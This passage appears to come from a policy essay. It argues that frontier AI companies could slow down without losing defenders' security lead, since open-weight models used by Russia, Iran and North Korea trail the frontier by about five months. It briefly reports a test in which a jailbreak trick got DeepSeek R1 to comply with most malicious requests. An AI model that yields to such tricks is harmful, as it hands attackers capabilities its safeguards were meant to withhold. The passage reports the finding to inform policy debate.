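Racing ahead wouldn't keep stronger models from Russia, Iran and North Korea, because the open-weight models they download improve roughly as fast as the frontier does, about five months behind. When American companies make an advance, these states will probably be able to download a model with similar abilities later. The leaders' pace therefore helps determine how quickly their adversaries' hacking tools improve. If the leaders slowed, the three states would probably have to wait longer for stronger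 models.

Safeguards on open models offer little protection. According to Anthropic, the American testing body CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

The best argument for staying ahead is that if defenders get a model that finds software flaws before attackers get one, they can repair the flaws first. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. A lead of five months over the best open models gives defenders about five months to make repairs, and a company can extend that time by releasing a dangerous model to defenders first.

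This is a reason to keep some lead over whatever model the attackers can get, but it doesn't require the leaders to go as fast as they can. If the leaders advanced at half speed and open models followed at the same distance, each new generation of attack tools would arrive later, giving defenders more time.

A company that slows its training needs to protect its weights better than one that keeps racing, because a stolen model keeps its value longer when the frontier moves slowly.
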